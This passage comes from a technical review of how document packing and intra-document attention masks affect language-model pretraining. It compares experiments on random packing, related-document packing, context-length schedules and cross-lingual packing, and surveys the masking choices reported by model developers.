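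Comparing the packed models with each other avoids this problem. Random packing and BM25 packing use the same windows and the same causal mask, and single-document scoring differs equally from the training format of both. BM25 packing still lowered perplexity relative to random packing, by 0.65 at 2K and 0.78 at 8K. So the content of neighboring documents in training affects how well a model later predicts a document on its own. This comparison doesn't show how much of the mask's advantage is due to format, because related documents also supply useful context, which a mask does not.

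The other tests partly address this objection. A prompt with 48 unrelated reviews looks more like a packed sequence than like a single document, and the masked model did better on such prompts overall. But random packing discourages a model from using earlier text, as discussed above. The 30-document test is fairer in this respect, since 29 of the documents are irrelevant and packed training teaches a model to ignore irrelevant documents. The masked model also did better on this test, which is the study's strongest evidence against the objection. However, a packed model learns to ignore text before an end-of-document token, and prompts of this kind do not normally contain one.

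Two further experiments could settle whether the gap comes from the test format. One would score all the models on documents that follow unrelated text, with the usual separator. The other would briefly train the packed models further on single documents. If this quickly closed the gap, the packed models would have learned nearly as much as the masked ones and only been tested in a less familiar format. Zhao and colleagues report neither experiment.

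The distinction matters less to people who use such a model. A prompt usually starts a new sequence with no unrelated document before it, so poorer results on single documents affect these users whatever the cause.

### Shorter context as a rival explanation

An intra-document mask removes unrelated text, but it also shortens the context. A token near the end of an 8K sequence can attend to about 8,000 earlier tokens without the mask and perhaps only a few hundred with it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that this shortening explains part of the mask's success.

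The researchers trained models of 120 million, 360 million and 1 billion parameters with windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens. The training data was about 30 billion tokens of web pages from SlimPajama, with up to 3.3 passes over the data for a total of 100 billion tokens. Shorter windows gave lower perplexity and better average scores on nine standard benchmarks, whether the researchers used random packing, BM25 packing or the mask. The advantage remained when they removed position information from the model. Since it appeared even in masked training, where no unrelated text is visible, context length must affect performance separately from contamination.

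The masked models had the lowest perplexity at every window size. In the masked 8K run, fewer than 1% of the contexts reached the full 8,192 tokens. The perplexity figures have the same weakness as those by Zhao and colleagues. They also favor models trained heavily on short contexts, because Zhu and colleagues scored documents in windows of 512 tokens.

Their training method, SkyLadder, starts with a very short window and lengthens it gradually. At training step t, the window in tokens is

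w(t) = min(8192, 32 + ⌊t/8⌋)

The pipeline still builds 8K sequences, but divides each into blocks of w tokens and lets tokens attend only within their block. The blocks reach full length after about 64 billion of the 100 billion training tokens. A model can be trained with the schedule, an intra-document mask, both or neither. The table shows average benchmark scores for the 1-billion-parameter models, all with random packing.

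| | 8K window throughout | Window grows from 32 tokens to 8K |
|---|---|---|
| No document mask | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| Intra-document mask | 47.4 | 49.3 |

Masking adds 1.1 points when the window is fixed but subtracts 0.7 when the window grows during training. Growing the window helps more than masking does, adding 3.7 points without a mask and 1.9 with one.

The schedule prevents some contamination early in training, since a 32-token block rarely contains the end of one document and the start of another. But web pages of the kind in this corpus average about 1,800 tokens, and the window passes that length after roughly 14% of training. From then on, a typical block in the unmasked run includes text from more than one document, yet that model finished with the highest score of the four. Unrelated text may do most of its damage early in training, before the model has learned to tell what is relevant,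 or the mask's benefit in the fixed-window runs may have come mostly from shorter contexts. The four scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance.

Context length alone cannot explain the results of Zhao and colleagues. Their packed models all had the same amount of text in context, but perplexity was considerably lower when that text was related. A reasonable reading of both studies is that the mask helps by removing distraction and by giving the model more practice on short contexts, though neither study measures the two effects separately.

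The studies' results conflict on long prompts. Zhu and colleagues tested 8K models on the 30-document task and on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval problems. With a fixed window, the masked model averaged 13.0 and the unmasked one 15.3. The training data may explain the conflict. In the mixture that Zhao and colleagues used, nearly 9% of the tokens came from books and scientific papers, which gave their masked models some training on full-length contexts. A masked model trained only on web pages gets hardly any. If this is right, a developer who applies the mask needs enough long documents in the training data.

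### Other languages, code and patient records

In *How Far Does the Sequence of Compositions Impact Multilingual Pre-Training?*, Ranaldi (2024) extended the work of Zhao and colleagues to multilingual data and found that grouping similar texts improved in-context learning and factual recall.

*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on a mixture of raw bytes and compressed versions of code, so that it learns quickly from the compressed data but can later work on bytes alone. Sequences of up to 16,384 symbols could contain both formats, and the researchers tested whether the model learns the connection between them by attending from one sample to another. Performance improved when they blocked that attention with a mask, so the connection must form mainly in the weights. The improvement also fits the large effect on code in the earlier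 study, but the paper shows it only in a chart, without exact figures or the size of the model. The researchers then used the mask by default in their other experiments, with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They ran no unmasked counterparts, so those experiments are not evidence about the mask's effect at 14 billion parameters.

The clearest measurement of chance variation comes from *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026). Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues trained models of about 50 million parameters on hospital records, with each patient's history written as a series of tokens for diagnoses, medications, test results and other events. The usual pipeline joins all histories into one stream and draws 2,048-token windows from it, so one patient's events can influence predictions for the next patient. The trained models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital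 or admission to intensive care by generating 20 possible continuations of a patient's history and counting how many contained the outcome.

Placidi and colleagues trained each version five times with different random seeds. The table shows the average over four prediction tasks, with the standard deviation across seeds. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above one who did not. AUPRC is similar but puts more emphasis on rare outcomes.

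| Measure | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.420 ± 0.017 | 0.430 ± 0.015 |
| AUROC | 0.844 ± 0.004 | 0.845 ± 0.004 |
| AUPRC | 0.486 ± 0.010 | 0.492 ± 0.004 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.655 ± 0.010 | 0.660 ± 0.009 |

All four measures improved slightly with the mask, but each difference is smaller than the spread among the unmasked runs. With five seeds, effects of this size are hard to distinguish from zero. Changing the sampling had a larger effect. With the mask still in place, sorting patients by the length of their history and giving short histories more weight raised F1 from 0.430 to 0.459.

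The small effect is surprising because fixed neighbors did clear damage in the HotpotQA experiment by Prato and colleagues. Here too, the stream kept the patients in a fixed order, so each history always followed the same unrelated one, and the full training run drew enough windows to cover the data about 450 times. One possible reason is that every patient's history opens with tokens for age, sex and similar details, which make the boundary obvious. Medical events also come from a vocabulary of only about 4,500 tokens, and the result may not hold for ordinary text.

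The same study suggests caution about perplexity as a measure, because a small reduction in prediction loss need not bring better results in use. Among the models with different patient weights, the one with the lowest loss had an AUROC of 0.834, while another with a slightly higher loss reached 0.861. Each figure comes from a single seed.

### Separating contamination from truncation

*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* uses strings of zeros and ones to show why cutting documents at the window's edge harms learning. A fair coin decides the first bit of a string, and each later bit copies the first with a fixed probability, say 0.9. A model trained on whole strings learns to predict that the second bit will match the first 90% of the time. If the pipeline cuts off the first bit, the model trains only on imperfect copies, and two copies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.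 When this model later reads a whole string, it relies too little on the first bit, and its average loss on the second is 0.350 instead of 0.325. More training data of the same kind would not remove this extra loss, which shrinks only as the model reads more of the string.

By analogy, a model that is often trained on the middle of a document without its opening learns to rely less on earlier text. A Python file may use a variable defined in another sequence, and a summary may mention a fact from a paragraph that the pipeline cut off.

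The experiments compared ordinary concatenation with best-fit packing, which avoids cutting documents unnecessarily. Two pairs of language models with 13 billion parameters were trained on 500 billion tokens, one pair with a 2K context window and the other with an 8K window. A pair of code models with 7 billion parameters was trained on 300 billion tokens. Best-fit packing gave relative improvements of 4.7% in reading comprehension, 9.3% in logical inference between sentences and 16.8% in the use of information in the prompt. Models trained with it made up to 58.3% fewer statements that the given text did not support. The paper reports the gain in writing programs as 9.2% in its abstract and 15.0% in its results section. Performance did not get significantly worse on any of the 22 tasks.

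Random packing harmed much the same abilities in the work of Zhao and colleagues, so only the design of an experiment can separate the effects of truncation from those of attention to unrelated text. Their mask comparison separates them fairly well. The procedure cuts the last document of a sequence in all four conditions, so truncation should affect the masked and unmasked models about equally. Truncation also cannot explain why random packing did worse on closed-book questions at 8K, because sequences four times as long have only a quarter as many edges where documents can be cut. The best-fit experiment separates the two effects less well. If its models could attend across documents, best-fit packing changed their exposure to unrelated text as well as the amount of truncation.

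### Model sizes

The truncation study used models of up to 13 billion parameters, but the mask comparisons with published numbers used much smaller ones, with about 50 million parameters for patient records and 0.3, 1 and 1.3 billion for text. Zhu and colleagues also tested models of 3 billion parameters to evaluate their window schedule.

The benefit of masking may shrink as models get larger or train longer. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues with a 2K window, the mask lowered perplexity by 20% in a 0.3-billion-parameter model and by 9% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The larger model also trained on more than eleven times as many tokens, so either its size or its longer training could explain the smaller gap. The two percentages also come from different test sets, and one is based on an average that gives all sources equal weight. After 150 billion tokens, the larger model was still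 clearly better with the mask.

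## Experiments in which attention across documents helps

The alternative to masking unrelated documents is to put related documents in the same training sequence and let the model attend across them. By the independence argument, an earlier document can help even a perfect predictor if it is related to the current one. Since 2023, several groups have built training sequences this way, and most report improvements.

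### Ordering a corpus by similarity

The best-known experiment is *In-context Pretraining*, by researchers at Meta AI and the University of Washington. They trained models of 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with an 8,192-token window, on 235 million English web pages (about 306 billion tokens). The randomly packed baselines were trained on the same pages, and only the order of the pages differed.

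To find related pages, the pipeline turns the first 512 tokens of each page into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The similarity of two pages is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The pipeline links each page to the ten most similar ones, forming a graph with links weighted by similarity. It also uses the similarity scores to delete near-duplicates.

The simplest way to use this graph is to put every page in a window with its ten neighbors. Pages that are neighbors of many others would then repeat often, so a model with a fixed training budget would see fewer different pages. The researchers also trained a model this way, and on most tests it did worse than a model trained with random packing.

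They looked instead for a route through the graph that visits every page once and maximizes the similarity between consecutive pages. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is infeasible to solve exactly for 235 million pages, so the pipeline builds the route greedily. It starts at a page with very few links and keeps moving to the most similar unvisited neighbor. When the current page has no unvisited neighbors left, it jumps to another unvisited page with few links. It starts from these pages because the route would otherwise visit their neighbors first and leave them beside unrelated text. Finally, the pipeline cuts the route into windows. The search took 6 hours on 32 GPUs and building the route took 12 hours on 20 CPUs, much less compute than the nine days on 128 GPUs needed to train the largest model.

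The table compares benchmark scores, in percent.

| Test | Random packing | Related packing |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning, seven tasks | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| Reading comprehension, six tasks | 37.6 | 43.2 |
| HotpotQA (one of the six) | 10.5 | 21.9 |
| Passages that contradict what the model has learned (NQ-Swap) | 39.6 | 45.8 |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved passages | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| Natural Questions, closed-book | 17.0 | 17.0 |
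| TriviaQA, with retrieved passages | 48.1 | 51.6 |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 49.3 | 48.0 |

The in-context averages here are calculated from the seven individual scores. The paper reports averages of 66.0 and 71.3, perhaps because it also counts an eighth dataset mentioned in its introduction.

Related packing helped wherever the prompt contained the information needed, most of all on HotpotQA's two-passage questions, but it did not help on closed-book questions. The researchers suspect that their model memorizes less. This may be because a training step pushes up the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to it. In the earlier biography example, where a related article raises p from 10% to 80%, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so training does less to store the fact in the model's weights.

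Perplexity also improved at every model size, and the gap was as large or larger in the bigger models. The objection about single-document scoring does not apply here, because the researchers joined the test documents in random order, as in the baseline's training data. The model trained on related pages still predicted the text better.

A smaller comparison used 1.5-billion-parameter models, tested on Wikipedia, and varied how closely related the pages in each training window were. Perplexity was 8.2 with random packing, 7.9 when the pages in a window came from the same one of 11,000 topic clusters, and 7.3 with the full method. When the full method was run without deleting near-duplicates, perplexity was 8.3, no better than with random packing. A model can copy a near-duplicate that appears earlier in its window, and it learns little from doing so.

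### What later comparisons added

Staniszewski, Tworkowski and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to training models for long inputs. Their method, SPLiCe (structured packing for long context), starts from one document, retrieves similar ones and joins them into a single long training example. Brief further training on such examples improved models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on long-context tasks, including HotpotQA.

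*In-context Pretraining* had no masked model for comparison, so it showed only that related neighbors are better than random ones. Zhao, Qu and colleagues included a masked model, and their BM25 packing came close to it in perplexity but scored well below it on closed-book questions at 8K. This agrees with the flat closed-book scores in the table above. Related packing is clearly better than random packing, but it has not beaten masking as a general pretraining method.

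### Packing articles for recall

The experiments by Prato and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they showed large gains on a closed-book test. The researchers started from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models on the articles behind the easy part of HotpotQA and, in separate runs, on a tenth of those behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions also require facts from several articles. The models then learned from example questions to take only a question and write out the title and text of each article they need, followed by the answer.

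Prato and colleagues scored each step. Title precision is the share of recalled titles that are correct. The hallucination rate is the share of correctly named articles whose text is wrong. Accuracy is the share of final answers that another language model judged correct. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B, in percent, with attention allowed between articles in the same sequence.

| Articles per sequence | HotpotQA title precision | HotpotQA hallucination rate | HotpotQA accuracy | 2Wiki hallucination rate | 2Wiki accuracy |
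|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no packing) | 65.63 | 15.52 | 58.64 | 9.15 | 69.84 |
| 2 | 70.69 | 11.09 | 63.74 | 2.03 | 75.06 |
| 4 | 71.80 | 13.40 | 64.63 | 1.32 | 76.68 |
| 6 | 71.36 | 20.65 | 62.85 | 1.78 | 76.86 |
| 8 | 69.69 | 27.69 | 62.07 | 2.77 | 75.63 |
| 10 | 68.41 | 47.40 | 57.73 | 4.90 | 76.15 |

On HotpotQA, accuracy was highest with four articles and fell back to about the unpacked level with ten. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 899 questions, which would give each accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 6-point gain with four articles is therefore probably real, but the 0.9-point drop below the unpacked level with ten amounts to eight questions and could easily be chance. The Llama models gained more, with accuracy rising from 56.7% to 67.5% in the 3B model with six articles, and from 64.3% to 72.3% in the 8B model with two, the only pack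 size tried at that scale.

Hallucination changed far more than accuracy, partly because the measure is strict. In one example from the paper, the model recalls an article about an episode of the series *Gotham* but calls it the 67th episode instead of the 68th. The article counts as hallucinated, although the model's answer to the question, DC Comics, is correct. Even so, almost half of the correctly named articles contained errors after training with ten articles per sequence, so the larger packs clearly damaged the model's memory of individual articles.

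### Testing whether attention causes the gain

Packing two articles per sequence also doubles the number of articles in each training step. To separate the effect of this increase from the effect of attention, Prato and colleagues changed the batch size and, in some runs, masked attention between articles. The table shows Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on HotpotQA.

| Articles per training step | No packing | Two per sequence, masked | Two per sequence, open attention |
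|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 60.07 | 61.18 | 63.74 |
| 128 | 59.18 | 60.29 | 65.74 |

With the mask, training on a pair is almost the same as training on the two articles separately, so the 1.1-point gaps between the first two columns roughly show how much the results vary for reasons other than attention. Allowing attention between the articles added 2.6 points in one row and 5.5 in the other. The smaller gain could be chance, but the larger one probably is not. This result is the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found with random packing, though it comes from one small model and one benchmark.

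Training also converged more slowly with open attention. At a batch size of 32 sequences, the training loss stopped falling after the model had read 1.6 million articles (counting repeats) without packing, 2.8 million with four per sequence and 5.5 million with eight. Training continued until that point in each case, so the packed models read more articles. The extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because the models with eight articles per sequence had the most training of the three settings but recalled the texts worse than the unpacked model.

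The gain also depended on varying the packs between passes. Keeping the same pairs in the same order on every pass was worse than no packing. When another run kept the same pairs but randomized the order within each pair on every pass, accuracy recovered from 56.95% to 61.18%, and the hallucination rate fell from 32.91% to 14.88%. In a fixed order, the second article always follows the first, so the model can learn to recall it using the first article as a cue, which will be missing at the test. When the order varies, each article comes first about half the time, and the model has to predict it without the other article.

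Repeatedly seeing the same articles together may also explain much of the rise in hallucination with packs of ten, perhaps as much as the number of documents in the sequence does. The researchers drew each sequence from the list of articles that the benchmark supplies with one question. A list of ten articles allows 45 different pairs but only one pack of ten. Repacking can then change only the order, and each article comes first only once in ten passes. The rise was much milder on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where even packs of ten left the hallucination rate below that of the unpacked model.

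### Why these packs are not random

Each list contains the articles needed for its question and others on similar subjects, which the benchmark includes as distractors. No sequence mixed articles from different lists. The experiment therefore tested attention between related documents, and its results provide little evidence about pipelines that pack unrelated documents together.

Packing may also have given the models part of the answer in advance. Part of the task is to name the articles that belong to a question, and a packed model, unlike the unpacked one, has already seen articles from the same list side by side. The paper describes drawing sequences from all the lists, presumably including those of the test questions, since the models had to learn those articles too.

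Seeing the right articles together cannot fully explain the result. Suppose a question needs two of the ten articles in its list. Random pairing puts those two in the same sequence on one pass in nine, while a pack of ten always does. Yet title precision was higher with pairs (70.7%) than with packs of ten (68.4%). The test format probably helped too. A model that writes out several related articles before answering produces text much like a packed training sequence, and can attend to what it has already written. The usual closed-book tests ask for the answer directly.

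Prato and colleagues did not train on packs of unrelated articles with attention allowed across documents. Doing so would show how much of the benefit depends on the articles in a pack being related.

### Stitching rewrites into long documents

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They first tried to reproduce *In-context Pretraining* on only 200 million tokens, with poor results, and suspected that so small a sample contained too few related documents. To check, they sorted a much larger collection (for example, 20 billion tokens) by similarity and took 200 million tokens from that ordering, so that the sample contained many related documents. Packing related documents together then lowered the loss considerably on matching test data, and the improvement grew with the density of related documents in the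 sample.

Rewriting each document is an easier way to get related text. In one experiment, researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. They then trained 300-million-parameter models on the originals and the rewrites, with a 4,096-token window and many passes over the data. They either shuffled the rewrites like ordinary documents or joined all rewrites of a document, with the original at the end, into what they call a megadoc.

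The effect of the mask depended on the data:

- With only the original documents, packed at random, the mask lowered the loss.
- With shuffled rewrites added, the mask made no difference beyond noise.
- With stitched rewrites and open attention, the loss was lower than with shuffled rewrites, masked or not.

The paper shows these results in a chart without exact numbers, but they are still informative because the model design and the original documents were the same throughout. If a mask blocked attention between documents, stitched and shuffled rewrites would be nearly the same training data, so the advantage of stitching must come mainly from attention between versions of the same text.

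In the main experiments, with 32 rewrites per document, the shuffled version reduced the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, which the researchers estimate would otherwise take 1.48 times as much original text. Stitching raised that figure to 1.64. Stitching also helped on documents of at most 621 tokens, so the benefit is not limited to long inputs. Some of the benefit came from longer training, because models could repeat the originals 32 times before overfitting on stitched data, compared with 16 times on shuffled data. When the researchers trained both versions with the settings that suited shuffled data, stitching still helped, but its advantage no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

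Placing the original last in a megadoc worked slightly better than placing it first, perhaps because the rewrites leave out detail and a model learns more from reconstructing the fuller text than from summarizing it.

Rewrites are an extreme case of related documents, but Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in natural text. They tested MultiNews, a collection of news reports grouped by event, and a run of web pages in the order a crawler visited them. Open attention gave a large benefit on both, but only when training repeated the data. They give no figures for these earlier experiments.

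### Attention between languages

Developers of multilingual models have another reason to allow attention across documents. They often have far more English text than text in the language they care about, and hope the model will transfer knowledge from English to that language. Trillion Labs' *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean-centered model trained on two trillion tokens, only about a tenth of which were multilingual. Each training sequence includes documents in at least two languages, such as English and Korean, and the mask allows attention between them. The company calls this cross-lingual document attention.

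The packing rule controls the languages in a sequence, but the report describes no step that matches documents by subject, so a Korean recipe could follow an English court ruling. Because the ruling would contain almost no information about the recipe, open attention would have to help by letting the model learn general links between the languages.

Trillion 7B shows that a developer can train a model successfully with attention across documents, but it is unclear whether the attention improved the model. When Trillion 7B answered an English question correctly, it also answered the Korean version correctly 77.5% of the time. The figure was 67.7% for a Llama 3.1 model of similar size and 77.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Trillion 7B reached this level with much less training than Qwen, which was trained on 17 trillion tokens, but the models also differ in their data, vocabulary and design. Trillion Labs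 ran controlled experiments on data quality, data diversity and vocabulary size, but not on the attention mask.

Matching documents by subject has better support. *Enhancing LLM Language Adaption through Cross-lingual In-Context Pre-training* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) continued training three existing models on pairs of Wikipedia articles about the same subject, one in English and one in another language. Long articles had to be split, so the pipeline put the opening paragraphs of both versions in one 4,096-token window, English first, and later paragraphs in the windows that followed. A comparison model trained on the same matched articles without this arrangement. Across six languages, the arrangement helped in all 18 combinations of model and language, adding an average of 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.3 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.8 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Wu and colleagues did not test a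 mask, and their method also changes where articles are cut, so attention may not account for the whole gain.

Evidence from within single documents also suggests that combining two languages helps translation mainly when their content closely matches. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed the roughly 2% of web documents that contain two languages and trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on the rest. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only documents that contain the same text in both languages raised it to 20.2. Restoring only documents that switch between languages without translating raised it to just 12.4, although there were about five times as many of them. Scores on tests of reasoning and understanding hardly changed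 throughout. These results give some reason to doubt the part of Trillion Labs' rationale that cites the benefits of language switching, although they concern the contents of documents and not attention between them.

### Relatedness, repetition or the task

Relatedness is the best-supported explanation for why attention across documents helps in some experiments and harms in others. Kim and colleagues found that, in the same models, the mask helped when neighboring documents were random and open attention helped when they were related. In *In-context Pretraining*, perplexity fell step by step as the neighbors became more closely related. Both results fit the independence argument. Relatedness helps only up to a point, since near-duplicates undid the benefit. Rewrites did not, presumably because a model cannot predict one version of a text just by copying another.

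Repetition cannot explain the difference by itself. *In-context Pretraining* achieved its gains with each page appearing only once in the training order, so related neighbors can help without repetition. Fixed neighbors also don't always do serious harm. Placidi and colleagues trained for hundreds of passes on patient records in which each history always followed the same unrelated one, and the mask made little difference. Repetition seems to change how a model uses related text. In the experiments by Prato and colleagues, fixed neighbors turned a gain in recall into a loss. In those by Kim and colleagues, natural related text helped only with repetition, even though their usual procedure kept the same windows on every pass. The two results are compatible if a fixed neighbor makes text easier to predict in general but harder to recall when that neighbor is absent.

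Whether training on related documents improves scores depends on the task. It teaches a model to draw on earlier text, which helps when the prompt contains useful passages or the model writes them out itself. It helps little when the model must answer directly from memory, and may even lead the model to memorize less. This explains why the closed-book results of Prato and colleagues differ from those of the pretraining studies. It cannot explain the harm from random packing, because Zhao and colleagues found that harm in closed-book questions, reading and in-context learning alike.

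None of these studies tested the mask against open attention on documents packed by searching the whole corpus. Zhao and colleagues chose related documents from a buffer of 3,072 at a time, whereas *In-context Pretraining* searched all 235 million pages and should have found much closer matches. If the benefit grows with the density of related text, as Kim and colleagues found at small scale, open attention with whole-corpus packing might equal or beat the mask in ordinary pretraining.

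## What model developers report from large training runs

Most developers who state their masking choice in recent reports use the intra-document mask for at least part of training. Their models are often far larger than the 1.3-billion-parameter models that Zhao and colleagues tested, so their reports are the main evidence on masking at scale, though few include numbers.

Over the past few years, developers have moved toward blocking attention between packed documents. In early 2024, Zhao and colleagues described allowing this attention as standard for models that generate text. A year later, Trillion Labs described masking at document boundaries as typical and presented its own choice to allow attention between documents in different languages as an exception.

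### Who masks, and at which stage

Meta trained its Llama 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, with a mask that prevents attention between documents in the same sequence. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the mask had limited impact in standard pretraining but was important in continued pretraining on very long sequences. Later developers often cite this finding, but Meta gives no scores to support it and does not say which model sizes it compared.

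The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on packed documents without masking between them, according to the V3 report as quoted in E. M. Freeburg's *The Announcement Carries the Cue*. DeepSeek did isolate examples from one another in fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists masking in pretraining as a difference from V3, which confirms that V3 was pretrained without it. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek doesn't explain the change, and comparing the two models would not isolate the mask's effect, because V4 also has a different architecture, more data and a packing method that cuts fewer documents.

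An attention mask alone cannot keep documents apart in DeepSeek-V4, because its attention layers save memory by compressing the keys and values of each group of 4 or 128 tokens into a single entry. If a group contained the end of one document and the start of the next, the entry would mix them, and no mask could separate them. The training code therefore compresses each packed document separately and discards leftover tokens that do not fill a group.

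Hugging Face masked attention between documents throughout the training of its 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. The announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), gives faster and more stable training on long contexts as the reason. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean model, reports choosing the mask after a small trial.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an intra-document mask for the stage that extends the context window. Freeburg checked the released training scripts and found an explicit masking setting for that stage, which uses 65,536-token sequences, but none for the main stages, which use 8,192-token sequences. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the main stages cover about 6.03 trillion tokens and the long-context stage covers 50 billion. If the scripts match the actual runs, over 99% of that model's training allowed attention across document boundaries.

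Several reports from 2026 describe smaller or more specialized models:

- Reflection AI masked its 16K-token sequences, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. It also describes a problem that a mask does not solve. The pieces of a very long document can dominate several batches in a row, which shows up as regular dips in the loss and spikes in the size of the updates.
- *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters that trained on packed web text with open attention. The researchers gave each safety-related document its own padded sequence, so no unrelated text preceded it. In some runs they inserted an assistant's reflection into these documents and blocked the rest of the document from attending to it.
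- *Screening Is Enough* (2026) compares several attention mechanisms, with masking switched off for all of them because some of the fast kernels did not support it. Ordinary attention no longer has this problem, but newer designs may.

Developers of diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, also mask attention between documents. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) and *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) both report doing this, the latter for a code model.

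| Model | Year of report | Stage and window | Attention between documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Pretraining at 8K, then longer windows | Masked |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Pretraining, 4K | Open |
| Trillion 7B | 2025 | Pretraining | Open between languages |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | Pretraining and extension, 4K to 64K | Masked |
| KORMo | 2025 | Pretraining | Masked |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Main stages, 8K | Open, judging by the scripts |
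| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Context extension, 64K | Masked |
| LLaDA2.0 | 2025 | Conversion to a diffusion model, 4K | Masked |
| Models compared in *Screening Is Enough* | 2026 | Pretraining, 4K | Open |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Pretraining, 4K to 1M | Masked |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* models | 2026 | Pretraining, 2K | Open for web text; safety documents kept alone |
| Diffusion model for code | 2026 | Training, 2K | Masked |
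| Beam | 2026 | Pretraining, 16K | Masked |

The table is good evidence of what these developers do, but weaker evidence that masking improves a model. Developers copy one another's training methods, and a mask that adds no overhead is worth adopting even if it helps little. Some successful models were trained with masking and others without it, so neither choice prevents a large run from working. The table also leaves out most of the closed models that people use, because their developers publish little about how they pack documents.

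Secondhand accounts also need some care. Freeburg quotes the Llama 3 and SmolLM3 reports accurately, but a chart caption in the same paper describes the main training stage of four model families, including Llama 3, as having no mask between documents, which conflicts with Meta's own account. Terms also vary. A Trillion Labs diagram uses "standard causal mask" for a mask that blocks attention between documents, while most researchers use that name for the mask that allows it.

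### Small tests at ordinary lengths

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes one of the few controlled tests by a model developer. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics and Python code, with and without the mask. The two runs had identical loss curves and benchmark scores, except that the model trained with the mask scored slightly higher on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The SmolLM3 announcement also mentions tests on 3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, in which every change the team adopted improved or maintained performance.

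More than 80% of the documents in the main datasets had fewer than 2,000 tokens, and SmolLM3's pretraining window was 4,096 tokens. A lack of cross-document attention is therefore unlikely to explain why the mask made no difference.

Hugging Face's result is hard to reconcile with that of Zhao and colleagues, whose mask lowered perplexity by 9% in a model of similar size. One difference is that Hugging Face compared training losses, for which the unmasked model could attend to neighboring documents, whereas Zhao and colleagues scored single documents. The discrepancy gives some support to the objection that single-document scoring favors masked models.

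The objection cannot fully explain the different results, because benchmark prompts also start without unrelated text, and Hugging Face found almost no difference on benchmarks either. The choice of tests may matter more, since Zhao and colleagues found large gains on long prompts of labelled examples, which general benchmarks rely on less. The training data also differed, and Hugging Face's contained only one programming language.

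KORMo's developers found a small gain from intra-document masking. They compared the ordinary causal mask and the intra-document mask, each with and without a limit that let a token attend only to the previous 1,024 tokens. The intra-document mask without this limit did best, with an average score of 44.48%, against 43.38% for the ordinary causal mask. Zhu and colleagues also found a 1.1-point difference on standard benchmarks with a fixed 8K window, but a difference this small could be chance in either study.

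In the KORMo test, the intra-document mask did better than the 1,024-token limit, although both shorten the context. This suggests that masking helps partly by removing unrelated text, not only by shortening the context, but the evidence is weak because the limit also cuts off useful text in long documents.

Together, these tests suggest that masking changes general benchmark scores by about a point or less at ordinary window lengths, which fits Meta's description of a limited impact. Masking could still have larger effects on in-context learning or recall, which an average over general benchmarks can hide.

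### Why longer windows change the choice

A longer window makes unrelated text a larger problem if developers fill it with the same short documents. The table below assumes documents of 400 tokens, about the median for web pages in FineWeb. The last column extends the earlier example of attention dilution and gives the score gap at which a token in the last document places 1% of its attention on unrelated text, if 32 tokens of its own document are relevant.

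| Window | Documents in the window | Attention pairs that cross a boundary | Score gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10 | 90% | 9.3 |
| 8,192 | 20 | 95% | 10.1 |
| 65,536 | 164 | 99.4% | 12.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 2,621 | 99.96% | 15.0 |

The share of token pairs that cross a document boundary is already high at 4,096 tokens and cannot rise much further, but the gap a model needs between the attention scores of relevant and unrelated tokens keeps growing with the window. A model that has learned to ignore 8,000 unrelated tokens must widen this gap by about 2 when the window grows to 65,536 tokens. It also has less time to adapt, because the long-context stage is usually short. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 8,192-token windows and only about 800 billion in longer ones. The larger gap and shorter training may explain why Meta found the mask important only for very long sequences,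 though Meta does not give a reason.

Developers mix many short documents into long-context training stages to preserve performance on short inputs. Freeburg notes that about two-thirds of the tokens in Olmo 3's long stage came from the previous training mixture, which is mostly short documents. If a mask blocks attention between documents, the model processes them much as it did before, despite the longer window. Without the mask, the model could attend to 65,000 tokens of unrelated text while processing a 400-token web page.

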